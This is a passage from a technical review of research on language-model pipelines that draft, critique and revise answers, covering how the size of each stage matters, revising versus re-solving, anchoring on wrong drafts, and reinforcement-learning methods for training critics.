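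Yang and colleagues do not report whether small revisers gain more from a strong critic than large ones do, but they could check with pipelines they have already run. Their reviser sweep paired revisers of every size with a 32B critic, and their test of whether a critique is needed paired them with a 0.6B critic. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first would show how much revisers of each size gain from the stronger critic.

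Other work gives some support for pairing a strong reviser with a cheap critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, critiques from weak models improved the answers of strong models whose weights stayed unchanged. The paper attributes this to the critic not having to solve the task, only to suggest a direction for revision that isn't misleading. It also identifies the quality of the critique as key, so a weak critic is acceptable only if its advice is sound.

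Yang and colleagues did not measure the saving, but it can be estimated. A model's computation per token grows roughly in proportion to its parameter count, so if all three stages wrote texts of equal length, replacing a 32B critic with a 0.6B one would cut the computation spent on writing by about a third. The replacement would lower scores by at most 4 points on PIE and 9 on Meeting Planning. Removing the 0.6B critic as well would save less than another 1%, so a pipeline that revises anyway gains little by leaving out a tiny critic.

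### How weak revisers damage good drafts

A weak critic usually made a pipeline less effective, but a weak reviser could make the output worse than the original draft. About a third of the combinations of task and reviser size (37 of 110) scored below the unrevised drafts: 12 of 30 in the main Qwen3 experiment, 9 of 30 in the repeat with the 14B model in the fixed stages, 8 of 30 in the repeat with the 8B model, and 8 of 20 with Gemma 3.

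The count with Qwen3 falls as the drafter gets weaker, which fits the break-even condition. But the evidence is thin, because the counts differ by only a few combinations and the critic shrank along with the drafter.

The 50 failures that Yang and colleagues read came from the most lopsided pipeline, in which a 32B model drafted and criticised and a 0.6B model revised. In the 41 cases without a misleading critique, the small reviser made the answer worse while trying to apply the advice. In one logic puzzle, it received the same correct critique as the 32B reviser but reassigned attributes that nobody had questioned. In the other nine failures, the small reviser followed a misleading critique.

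Misleading feedback appeared in nine of the 50 failures, or 18%. On ZebraLogic, 30% of all the large critic's feedback was misleading, so bad advice does not seem unusually common among the failures. The comparison is loose, because the other tasks may have different rates, but it strengthens the case that the reviser mainly caused the failures.

Yang and colleagues also report that the 32B reviser, given the same material, generally kept the correct parts and ignored the misleading advice. This is partly due to how they chose the sample. In all 50 cases, the small reviser's answer was worse than both the draft and the 32B reviser's answer, which excludes any case where the large reviser did equally badly. We can therefore learn from the sample how a small reviser fails, but not how often a large one avoids the same mistakes.

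A small reviser can improve a draft. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on programming problems and gave the reviser the results of running the draft. Llama 3.2 3B solved 76.6 of 164 problems on its own, averaged over five runs, and 94.0 after revising its own programs. Unlike in the lopsided pipeline above, the reviser was as strong as the drafter and had information that the drafter lacked. Replacing the drafter with a Qwen model barely changed the result, at 93.6 problems. Using a 3B model specialised for code in both roles raised it to 139.6. That model is nominally the same size as Llama 3.2 3B but much stronger at programming.

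The failures also depend on the form of the reviser's task. The reviser rewrites the whole answer, so even to correct one word it must copy everything else accurately. It might make fewer copying errors if it could submit only the changes. For code, a more direct protection is to run the draft and the revision on the same tests and keep the draft if the revision fails them or runs more slowly. With good tests, even a very weak reviser would then do little harm beyond adding an extra call.

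### Prompts and settings

Some of the results may depend on the examples in the prompts. The drafter's sample answer for Meeting Planning is wrong. It has the traveller meet Emily at 8:08 p.m., although she is available only from 8:00 a.m. to 3:30 p.m., and meet Joseph six hours after he has left. The critic's prompt uses the same plan to illustrate mistakes, and only the reviser's prompt contains a correct plan. The drafter's sample solution for ZebraLogic is also wrong. It puts the owner of a Samsung phone in a colonial house, but according to the clue the house is Victorian.

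If the experiments used these prompts as printed, the drafters learned from examples of failure while the revisers saw what a good plan looks like. This would make the drafts worse and leave the revisers more to fix, much like the incomplete drafting prompt that Huang and colleagues found in an earlier study. It could also exaggerate the reviser's importance on these two tasks, because the instructions would have weakened the drafts at every model size.

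The PIE example has a different flaw. The original program counts duplicates by rescanning the whole list for every item. The sample draft fixes this by counting each value once, but the sample critique still lists the repeated scanning as a problem and recommends the method the draft already uses. The sample revision then replaces a short, correct program with a longer one that works the same way. The example thus shows the reviser how to rewrite a good program in response to a mistaken critique. A 32B model can probably do that without introducing a bug, but a 0.6B model may not. PIE is also the task on which the Qwen3 reviser's range reaches 50 points. Yang and colleagues did not test other prompts, so we don't know how much of that range comes from the example.

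Their settings were also narrow. Each pipeline revised only once, and the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This gave one output per question and no measure of how much results vary between runs. Qwen3 models can reason at length before they answer, but each stage was limited to 700 tokens, which left little room for that reasoning. The results therefore describe models that answer almost immediately. A small critic might find more errors if it had thousands of tokens for checking, but a drafter with the same freedom might leave fewer errors to find.

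Yang and colleagues limited Meeting Planning to at most five people and ZebraLogic to at most ten cells, because their largest model struggled with harder instances. A 0.6B critic can compare one appointment with one set of opening hours. It would probably fall further behind a large critic on a puzzle with many more cells, where an error may become visible only after a chain of deductions. The finding that a tiny critic is nearly as good as a large one may therefore not extend to tasks where finding the error is the hard part.

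### Other experiments on the three roles

*Generate-Feedback-Refine* (Pan, Phang and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of the model that drafted, the model that gave feedback and the model that revised. It used three collections of programming tasks: MBPP (short Python problems), APPS (which includes competition problems) and DS-1000 (data analysis). Yang and colleagues later presented their work as the first systematic study of how to allocate capacity across the three stages, without citing this paper. Their claim could still hold if limited to studies of parameter counts across several kinds of task.

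Pan and colleagues studied whether weaker models could usefully criticise stronger ones, which would give people one way to supervise systems more capable than their checking tools. The weaker models' feedback was sometimes as effective as that of stronger models. This agrees with the later finding about small critics, but Pan and colleagues do not go so far as to claim that the critic's strength rarely matters.

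The results also varied with the task. Feedback and revision consistently improved performance on APPS and DS-1000. On MBPP they mainly helped weaker drafters, perhaps because strong drafters make few mistakes on short problems. If the experiment had used only MBPP, it would have been easy to conclude that strong models don't benefit from revision.

An older experiment compared models of different sizes but did not separate the stages. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, trained three models on up to 1,000 examples of human-written critiques and revisions. Each trained model then criticised and revised drafts by its own untrained version, and GPT-4 compared the results on 80 prompts. With 800 training examples, GPT-4 preferred the revision 65.0% of the time for the 6B model, 74.7% for the 20B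 model and 81.6% for the 40B model. Model size increased at all three stages together, and the models came from different families, so the trend cannot be attributed to the reviser or even to size alone.

In another of their comparisons, two 40B models revised the same drafts by Vicuna-13B. They had the same base model and the same training in critique and revision, and differed only in their earlier general instruction training. GPT-4 preferred one model's revisions in 63.1% of comparisons and the other's in 53.1%. Earlier training therefore made a difference of ten percentage points, although the critic and the reviser again changed together.

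Jin and colleagues also tested criticism and revision separately, with ChatGPT scoring the results from 1 to 5. Critiques by the two 40B models scored 3.0 and 3.2, compared with 3.7 for ChatGPT's. The models' revisions based on a given critique scored 4.86 and 4.90, compared with 4.99 for ChatGPT's. Jin and colleagues concluded that future work should focus on better critiques, which seems to contradict the finding that the critic matters least.

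However, the two studies measured different things. The revision score measured how well a new answer followed the critique, and nearly every answer scored close to full marks. A reviser could follow the critique and still spoil a correct passage elsewhere, which is the most common fault in the failures that Yang and colleagues read. The training data may also have helped, because Jin and colleagues told the people writing the revisions to change only what the critique mentioned.

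With that training, the better 40B model could revise the work of a stronger one. GPT-4 preferred its revisions to ChatGPT's original answers in 56.6% of comparisons after one round and 65.9% after five. On a test of 80 prompts, 56.6% is close to an even split, though human judges preferred the revisions at a similar rate, 58.2%. The revisions improved ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge, common-sense and role-play prompts, but not to code, mathematics, estimation or writing prompts.

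## When a strong model revises a weak draft, what does the draft add?

When a strong model revises a weak model's draft and the answer improves, the reviser may have corrected the draft, or it may have ignored the draft and solved the task itself, which is called re-solving. Comparing accuracy before and after revision doesn't distinguish the two. The difference matters to a designer because a reviser that re-solves everything would do as well without a draft.

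### Four answers to every question

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated the two possibilities by collecting four answers to each question:

- x₁: the drafter's answer
- x₂: the reviser's answer after it reviews that draft
- x₃: the reviser's answer to the question alone, using the drafter's prompt
- x₄: the reviser's answer after it reviews an empty placeholder, using the same prompt as x₂

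If the symbols also stand for the accuracy of each answer, the total gain splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first part is the re-solving effect, the gap between the two models when each answers directly. The second is the scaffold effect, the gain from being asked to review something, even something empty. The third is the content effect, what the real draft adds beyond the placeholder. The equation is true by arithmetic because x₃ and x₄ cancel, so it isn't evidence of three separate processes inside the model.

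For multiple-choice questions, the placeholder consists of two stock reasons and an arbitrary letter. For programming problems, it is a stub of valid code that does nothing. In pair 1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite drafts and GPT-5-mini revises. In pair 2, GPT-4o-mini drafts and Gemini 3 Flash revises. The table gives accuracy in percent and effects in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Pair | Draft | Revision | Direct answer | Placeholder | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
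|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1 | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA | 2 | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2 | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

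### Multiple-choice questions

On GPQA, re-solving accounts for all of pair 2's gain from revision. GPT-4o-mini's drafts are right 33.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash's revisions 87.4%, a gain of 54 points. But Gemini 3 Flash scores 89.9% when it answers without a draft, 2.5 points higher than when it revises one.

The remaining differences are small. Of the 198 questions, Gemini 3 Flash got four right only with the real draft and ten right only with the placeholder, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.18). Direct answers were correct on five more questions than revisions were, which is no more conclusive.

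Fix and break rates would not have exposed the problem. Ning and colleagues' published counts show that revision fixed 110 of the 132 wrong drafts (83%) and broke 3 of the 66 right ones (5%), which would seem excellent. But without seeing the drafts, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 114 of the 132 questions with wrong drafts and missed 2 of the 66 with right ones. A high fix rate can therefore come entirely from re-solving the questions.

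The other multiple-choice results are similar. In pair 1 on GPQA, revision scored three points above the direct answer. The content effect of +4.5 might be real (p = 0.095), but most of the gain still came from re-solving. On Humanity's Last Exam, neither content effect was significant, and pair 2 again did worse with the draft than without it, by 19 of 451 questions. It is simpler to send questions like these straight to the stronger model, an option discussed below under routing.

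However, the prompt for these drafts allowed only two short reasons and a letter, so a reviser that rejected the letter had almost no reasoning to reuse.

### Code and the pull of a bad draft

Ning and colleagues used 1,054 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. On these, the reviser scored higher with a weak draft than when it answered directly, by 22.8 points in pair 1 and 35.0 in pair 2. It scored higher still with a placeholder that contained no solution, and the negative content effects were significant in both pairs. Without the placeholder, the gains over answering directly would have suggested that the drafts were very useful.

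The harm comes from the wrong drafts. In pair 2, the drafter failed 754 problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 608 of these when it reviewed the placeholder and 527 when it reviewed the wrong draft. On the 300 problems where the draft was right, it solved 298 with the placeholder and 296 with the draft. In pair 1, the reviewer solved 403 of the 521 problems with wrong drafts when it reviewed the placeholder and 368 when it reviewed the draft, and there was almost no difference on the rest.

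Ning and colleagues attribute the harm to anchoring, the tendency of a reviser to stay close to the draft. A program contains many concrete choices, such as how to read the input and which functions to define. A reviser that keeps those choices may fix the visible bug but leave a fragile design in place. In pair 1, the content effect is −0.6 points on easy problems, −3.4 on medium ones and −5.1 on hard ones. This fits the explanation, since drafts for harder problems are more often wrong from the start.

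### Did the direct prompt hold the reviser back?

The scaffold effects of 25.9 and 42.9 points are large for a stub that does nothing. Ning and colleagues suggest that seeing something that looks like code changes the task from writing a solution from scratch to completing and repairing one. Different instructions could also explain the effects. The direct and review prompts both ask for code only, but the review prompt first tells the model to review the solution carefully, find errors and weak logic, and produce an improved version. The scaffold effect therefore includes any effect of those instructions as well as that of the stub.

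An ablation in the paper suggests that the stub's details hardly matter. When Ning and colleagues replaced it with a generic function that only raises an error, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.4% in pair 1 and from 86.0% to 85.1% in pair 2. They kept the review instruction the same, so this ablation can't show how much of the gain came from it.

Some results suggest that the direct answers were worse than they should have been. GPT-5-mini solved only 74.8% of the *easy* problems directly, against 94.7% with the placeholder. When asked directly, it also failed 197 problems that it solved both with the draft and with the placeholder, and that the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved directly. Those problems were probably not too hard for GPT-5-mini.

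The scaffold effect also depends on the reviser. When the roles were reversed, it was +9.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and −1.7 for GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. This difference would make sense if the review prompt led reasoning models to think for longer. If the stub instead supplied useful structure, one might expect the weakest programmer to benefit most.

Differences in thinking could matter a great deal, as the AIME results of Sun and colleagues showed. Two websites reproduce LiveCodeBench scores for GPT-5-mini from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. LLMBase's *GPT-5 mini (medium)* gives 69.2% at medium effort, and Dataconomy's *GPT-5 mini (minimal)* gives 54.5% at minimal effort, though it omits the decimal point. The direct answers in pair 1 scored 61.1%, between the two. The websites' figures are second-hand and come from a different test setup, so they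 are only a rough guide. Still, effort may not explain all of the 26-point scaffold effect in pair 1, because the gap between the two published scores is only 15 points.

A useful test would give the model no draft and directly prompt it to solve the problem carefully and check its work. Token counts for each condition would show whether the review prompt led the model to think more. Until someone runs these tests, the scaffold effect on code is best read as a difference between two prompts.

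The content effect does not have this problem, because the real draft and the placeholder came with the same prompt. If the placeholder score is closer to what the reviser can do alone, the results for code and multiple choice are less different than they first appear. In both, a weak draft did not reliably help the strong reviser, and on code it lowered the score.

### Reversing the roles

Ning and colleagues also had the stronger model in each pair draft and the weaker one revise.

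| Benchmark | Pair | Strong draft | Weak model's revision | Weak model's direct answer | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 62.6 | +14.6 |
| GPQA | 2 | 89.9 | 57.6 | 34.3 | +26.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 14.2 | +2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2 | 41.7 | 22.0 | 11.1 | +12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 59.5 | 64.6 | 52.2 | +3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 28.2 | +25.1 |

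The strong drafts helped the weak revisers in every row, and all the content effects are significant except the one for pair 1 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the drafter was right only 18% of the time. Drafts are therefore unlikely to be useless in general. The value of a draft depends on how good it is compared with what the reviser could do alone.

The results don't show that a weak model should revise a strong one's work. Weak revision lowered accuracy on all four multiple-choice rows, and in one of them GPT-4o-mini's revisions reduced it from 89.9% to 57.6%. On code, weak revision raised accuracy, but the strong drafts came from the doubtful direct prompt. Gemini 3 Flash solved 43.7% of the problems when drafting and 86.0% when reviewing a placeholder, so a better drafting prompt might have removed the gain.

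The multiple-choice placeholder is not perfectly neutral either. Its letter is usually wrong, which could mislead a weak reviser, and it includes a statement that it doesn't address the question, which gives any reviser a reason to start over. The weak revisers scored 0.7 to 5.1 points lower with the placeholder than when they answered directly, though none of the differences was significant. Compared with answering directly, revising the strong GPQA drafts still raised the weak revisers' scores by 9.6 and 23.2 points.

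### How far the result reaches

The experiment tested only two pairs of small, cheap models, and GPT-4o-mini was already old in 2026. Each condition ran once at the providers' default settings, without a fixed random seed. Because the experiment included both role orders, every model answered every question directly twice. A model's accuracy differed by up to 1.6 points between the two runs, so the 3.1-point harm in pair 1 on code is less certain than the 7.9-point harm in pair 2.

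Ning and colleagues checked programs only against LiveCodeBench's public test cases, so a program that fails on unusual inputs could still count as correct. They also combined critique and revision in one call, so the experiment doesn't show what a separate critique would add, or whether it would lead the reviser to keep more or less of the draft. The experiment also doesn't show how much re-solving took place in the stage-by-stage size study described above, which used different tasks and gave the reviser a written critique.

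### Anchoring in other experiments

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested much stronger revisers. They gave eleven reasoning models hard problems with no draft, or with one or two wrong drafts by capable open-weight models, and told the models to check each draft before solving the problem. On 13 questions from AIME 2025, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. On ten questions from AIME 2024, neither lost as much as a point, while the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. Frontier models therefore resist a bad draft much better than small ones, though not completely.

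The experiment also included GPQA, where GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 58.2% to 35.7%. Ning and colleagues found a content effect near zero on the same benchmark, but they used both right and wrong drafts, and the help from right drafts can offset the harm from wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues showed only wrong drafts, on questions hard enough that capable models sometimes fail.

To measure anchoring itself, they used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be represented as a tree of operations, so a program can count the edits needed to turn one solution into another. Answers the model wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers it wrote without one. Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the resemblance and, on most benchmarks, did not restore accuracy.

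Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it found an error in a draft. On the AIME 2024 questions with a wrong draft, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached with no draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

A model's own draft can also anchor it. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small Qwen2.5-Coder models up to eight further attempts at each programming task they had failed. Some retries used only the original prompt, and others added the failed program. The table gives the percentage of 378 tasks eventually solved.

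| Model size | Fresh attempts | Failed program and a notice that it is wrong | Failed program and test output | Test output and a written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Models that saw their failed program reproduced it almost unchanged in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh attempts. The penalty was largest for the models with the worst first attempts, including those in a second model family, and at 7 billion parameters it was too small to distinguish from zero. Verma also shows that the measured benefit of repair depends on the baseline. When the 1.5B model repaired its program using test output, it scored 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts.

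*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports similar behavior in a 7B model that was shown a smaller model's drafts during mathematics training. The model learned to copy correct drafts almost directly and to make only minimal edits to wrong ones.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating the content effect. One model answered a question, and a second model was shown either that answer or a neutral placeholder before answering the same question. The second model also received the evidence it needed, such as the relevant passages or a database description. Across five benchmarks and five receiving models, seeing the first answer instead of the placeholder changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to +3.3.

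That average combines gains and losses. Of the 2,667 items the second model solved on its own, it got 297 (11%) wrong when it could see the first model's answer. The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and benchmark. Gong and colleagues examined 82 such losses and found that in 77 the second model had adopted the first model's specific wrong answer. Whether the prompt attributed the answer to a teammate or to an unverified tool made no clear difference, and an instruction to put the evidence first did not reduce the losses.

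Discarding drafts that look wrong could help, but it requires a good error detector. When Gong and colleagues removed the first answer on items where it was right, accuracy fell by 21 to 25 points. They calculate that, to break even, about 66% of the discarded drafts would have to be wrong on a database benchmark where most first answers were wrong, and about 94% on a question set where few were.

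### Wrong drafts that help

A draft can reach the wrong answer and still contain a step the reviser needs. In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had a model combine five earlier attempts at a problem, then removed one attempt at a time. On one problem about rolling metal, all five attempts had wrong answers, but one that answered 1.73 mm included a formula that yields the correct 7.00 mm. The combining model succeeded in 13 of 40 trials with all five attempts, in none of 20 without the attempt containing the formula, and in 19 of 20 without a different attempt.

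Researchers selected 73 wrong attempts that had seemed to help Google's Gemma model and retested them. Of these, 34 helped again, compared with at most about 21 expected by chance. Wrong attempts that had originally helped also beat neutral text of the same length by 20 points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. But the result depends heavily on one benchmark, the evidence from a second model family is weaker, and no method they tried reliably identified the useful errors in advance. Across all the problems, showing the model five attempts was no better than having it solve the problem alone.

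Gong and colleagues found a similar split in one of their question sets. Wrong answers from Kimi K2.6 raised accuracy by 19.1 points on questions the receiver couldn't solve alone and lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on questions it could. In most of the cases where a wrong answer helped, the correct answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning, which was about four times as long as GPT-4o-mini's. Ning and colleagues might therefore have found more value in weak drafts if they had let the drafters include their reasoning.

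### Long-form writing

Re-solving is harder to define when a task has no single right answer. A fresh essay and a careful revision may be equally good but have almost no sentences in common. In some writing tasks, the reviser cannot start over because the draft contains the material it needs. For example, a model cannot write someone's personal story from the instruction "improve this" alone.

In such tasks, replacing the draft is an error. *Reviser* (2026) compared small models that output edits with models of the same size that rewrite the whole text. On removing bias from sentences, the editing models scored 66.5 and 68.7 on a measure of which words a revision keeps, adds and deletes, while the rewriting models scored 49.0 and 57.2. Leaving the text unchanged scored 69.1. Rewriting did better than editing on correcting grammar.

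A reviser may also keep a draft's content but move the prose towards its own style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) analysed 2,700 rewrites that three models made of 300 personal narratives. When asked only to improve the texts, all three models varied the vocabulary more, used fewer contractions and used the first person less often.

Research reports are closer to the benchmarks above, because a model with the same sources could write one from scratch. Studies usually compare the revised report only with its draft. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), rounds of editing made reports more readable and kept or improved their benchmark scores. *FrankenReport* (2026) reports that some gains from later passes shrink when a stronger model writes the first version, because that version is already close to the maximum for coherence. Neither comparison shows whether the reviser needed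 the draft.

Chen, Li and colleagues come closer in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) by checking what each revision preserves. They scored reports against a list of points that a good answer should cover, and counted a covered point as broken if its score fell after revision. When a user asked for one missing point, OpenAI's research agent supplied it 93.6% of the time but broke 29.7% of the points already covered. When the user asked only for a change of format, it still broke 14.8% of them. The other four agents had similar trouble, and neither better prompts nor a dedicated reviser solved it.

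A high break rate could mean that the agent edited carelessly or that it rewrote much of the report. To tell which, the same agent could write a new report without the draft, using the same sources, instructions and effort. If the revision left out about as many of the draft's points as the new report did, starting from the draft did little to preserve them. Blind judges could then compare the overall quality of the revision and the new report, which would be the long-form equivalent of the direct answer in Ning and colleagues' experiment.

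## What makes a critic useful besides its strength?

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the critic's size mattered less than the drafter's or the reviser's. But critics differ in more than size. Developers can train a model specifically to criticise, and a designer can pick a critic from a different model family than the drafter, hoping the two will make different mistakes.

### Detecting, locating and advising

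A critic has to detect that a draft is wrong, locate the fault and write advice the reviser can use. For the San Francisco plan, that means noticing that the schedule breaks a constraint, pointing to Nancy's meeting and proposing 11:15 as the new start. If the critic misses an error, the reviser will probably leave it in place. If it reports an error in a correct draft, the reviser may introduce a real one. If it points to the wrong part, or asks for a change the reviser can't make, the pipeline spends compute on a critique that doesn't improve the draft.

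Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated how much this matters over many rounds. With their weak critic, the reviser fixes 15% of wrong answers and breaks 30% of right ones. With their strong critic, it fixes 30% and breaks 10%. By the break-even formula, repeated revision would move accuracy towards 33% with the weak critic and 75% with the strong one, whatever the starting accuracy.

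*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, measured detection on its own. It gave 17 models the same set of about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, common sense, code and other fields. Each model judged whether the answers were right and then tried to correct them. The models are now old, but the design is useful because every critic judged the same drafts.

The critique score was F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the critic flags. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.0 and GPT-3.5 scored 59.9. Random guessing would score 50.8, but calling every answer wrong would score about 68, because about 52% of the answers were wrong. Among the critics given worked examples, only GPT-4 scored higher than that.

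Poor error detection reduced accuracy. The original answers were 48.4% right on average, and correction lowered that to 46.5%. When Lin and colleagues let the models correct only the wrong answers, the average rose to 55.1%.

Critique scores generally rose with a model's ability to answer the questions itself. But Phi-2, a small model, answered 45.2% of the questions correctly and scored only 25.8 as a critic, while Vicuna-33B answered 42.3% correctly and scored 51.8. Models were also worse at criticising than at answering on tasks that depend on small details, such as counting objects, but better at criticising on mathematics and code.

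Stronger models were better at judging other models' answers, and weaker models' answers were easier to judge. Yet some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers at least as well as that model did itself. Lin and colleagues compared only the models' right-or-wrong verdicts, not whether they could locate a fault or explain how to fix it. The comparison therefore doesn't support their conclusion that weaker models could sometimes correct a stronger model's output more effectively than it could correct itself.

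### When tests detect the error

If good tests can check a draft, the critic no longer has to detect errors. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran each draft program against the full set of tests, gave any failing program and its error message to a feedback model, and asked the original model for a repair. Differences between feedback models should therefore reflect how well they locate faults and give advice.

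Replacing Code Llama's feedback with feedback from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, or GPT-3.5's with GPT-4's, always worked better than both the weaker model's own feedback and a baseline that drew the same number of fresh programs. The comparison is slightly weakened because a model that used its own feedback wrote the feedback and the repair in a single call, while pairs of different models used two calls.

They also asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 GPT-4-written programs that had failed their tests. GPT-4 then tried to repair them using either these explanations or its own.

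| Problem difficulty | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's feedback | Repairs that passed with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Olausson and colleagues read 80 critiques from each source and judged 32 of GPT-4's to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers'. They also say the programmers were better at suggesting large changes, but among the critiques that seemed correct, 27% of GPT-4's and 29% of the programmers' suggested one. Accuracy is therefore the more likely explanation for the difference. The programmers were also judging someone else's code, while GPT-4 was judging its own, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from skill and how much from a fresh point of view.

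Bugs in competition programs are hard to find, which may be why a stronger critic added more here than in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. A small preliminary test by Xie and colleagues also found that stronger critics helped more. They gave untrained Qwen2.5-Coder critics the test results and paired them with a 32B drafter from the same family. The 7B critic brought no improvement, the 14B critic raised the number of solved problems by 30% and the 32B critic raised it by 50%. These percentages would fit a baseline of only ten solved problems, in which case the 32B critic led to just five more solved problems than the 7B critic.

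### Training a critic on the revisions it causes

It is hard to say whether a critique is good, but often easy to say whether the revision is. Xie and colleagues used this to train a critic with a method they call CTRL. A frozen model writes a program, and the critic writes several critiques of it. The frozen model then revises the program once for each critique. A revision that passes all the tests earns its critique a reward of 1, and any other revision earns 0. Training makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely, using

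advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one critique in a group of four leads to a passing program, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that draft. Training therefore concentrates on drafts where the choice of critique affects the outcome.

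Both the critic and the drafter it trained with were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, with its original drafter and with GPT-4o. The critic received no test results. The fix and break rates in the table are calculated from the shares of all programs that Xie and colleagues report. All figures are percentages.

| Drafter and reviser | Critic | Fix rate | Break rate | Solved after one revision | Solved after five |
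|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7.9 alone) | Qwen, untrained | 2.5 | 23.1 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen | GPT-4o | 5.3 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen, trained | 5.1 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o (20.6 alone) | Qwen, untrained | 4.4 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen, trained | 6.3 | 12.4 | 23.0 | 25.5 |

With Qwen as drafter, the trained critic led to about as many fixes as GPT-4o's critiques but far fewer broken programs. With GPT-4o as drafter, it led to more than twice as many fixes as GPT-4o's own critiques. A critic can therefore help a drafter that is much better at the task than the critic is. But the advantage didn't hold on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4o solved 33.4% of the problems with the trained critic, 34.8% with its own critiques and 35.4% with the untrained Qwen critic.

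A critic can give more accurate verdicts without helping the reviser more. Before the reward-based training, Xie and colleagues taught their critic to imitate critiques that it had written with access to test results. This raised its average F1 for detection from 61.2 to 68.6, but Qwen still solved only 8.4% of the problems with its help, no more than with the untrained critic. The reward-based training then raised the share solved to 11.8%, while F1 rose only to 69.1, so most of the benefit must have come from what the critiques led the reviser to do.

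The trained critic's critiques often led the reviser to rewrite the program substantially. Revisions had an average code similarity to the draft of 0.31 with the trained critic, compared with 0.48 with self-critique. During the imitation stage, the critic had seen critiques that recommended starting again when a program failed completely. It may therefore help partly by keeping the reviser from anchoring on a bad draft, the problem described above.

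### Teaching the verdict separately

A reward that depends only on the revision can leave a critic poor at detecting errors. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three such rewards on mathematics problems. Two of them, one that rewarded a correct final answer and one that rewarded a net improvement, produced conservative critics that mostly encouraged the reviser to leave its answer alone. The third gave 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one, and produced an aggressive critic that led to more repairs but also put more right answers at risk. Each critic became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

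The remedy splits training into two stages. The first stage rewards the critic only for correctly judging whether the draft is right. The second rewards it for a correct revision, gives a smaller reward for a correct judgment, and penalizes it for drifting too far from the model produced by the first stage.

With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, accuracy on MATH was 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The CTRL critic's verdicts were correct 71.4% of the time, and the two-stage critic's were correct 85.2% of the time. On the algebra questions in AQuA, the two-stage critic raised the score by only 2.4 points compared with using no critic.

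Xi and colleagues separated the effects on MATH in an ablation with the 3B model. A critic that had only imitated example critiques brought accuracy to 44.2%. Training the verdict raised it to 45.9%, and rewarding good revisions as well raised it to 48.6%. When they skipped only the verdict stage, accuracy was 47.6%, so most of the gain on this benchmark was available without it. On AQuA, skipping it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

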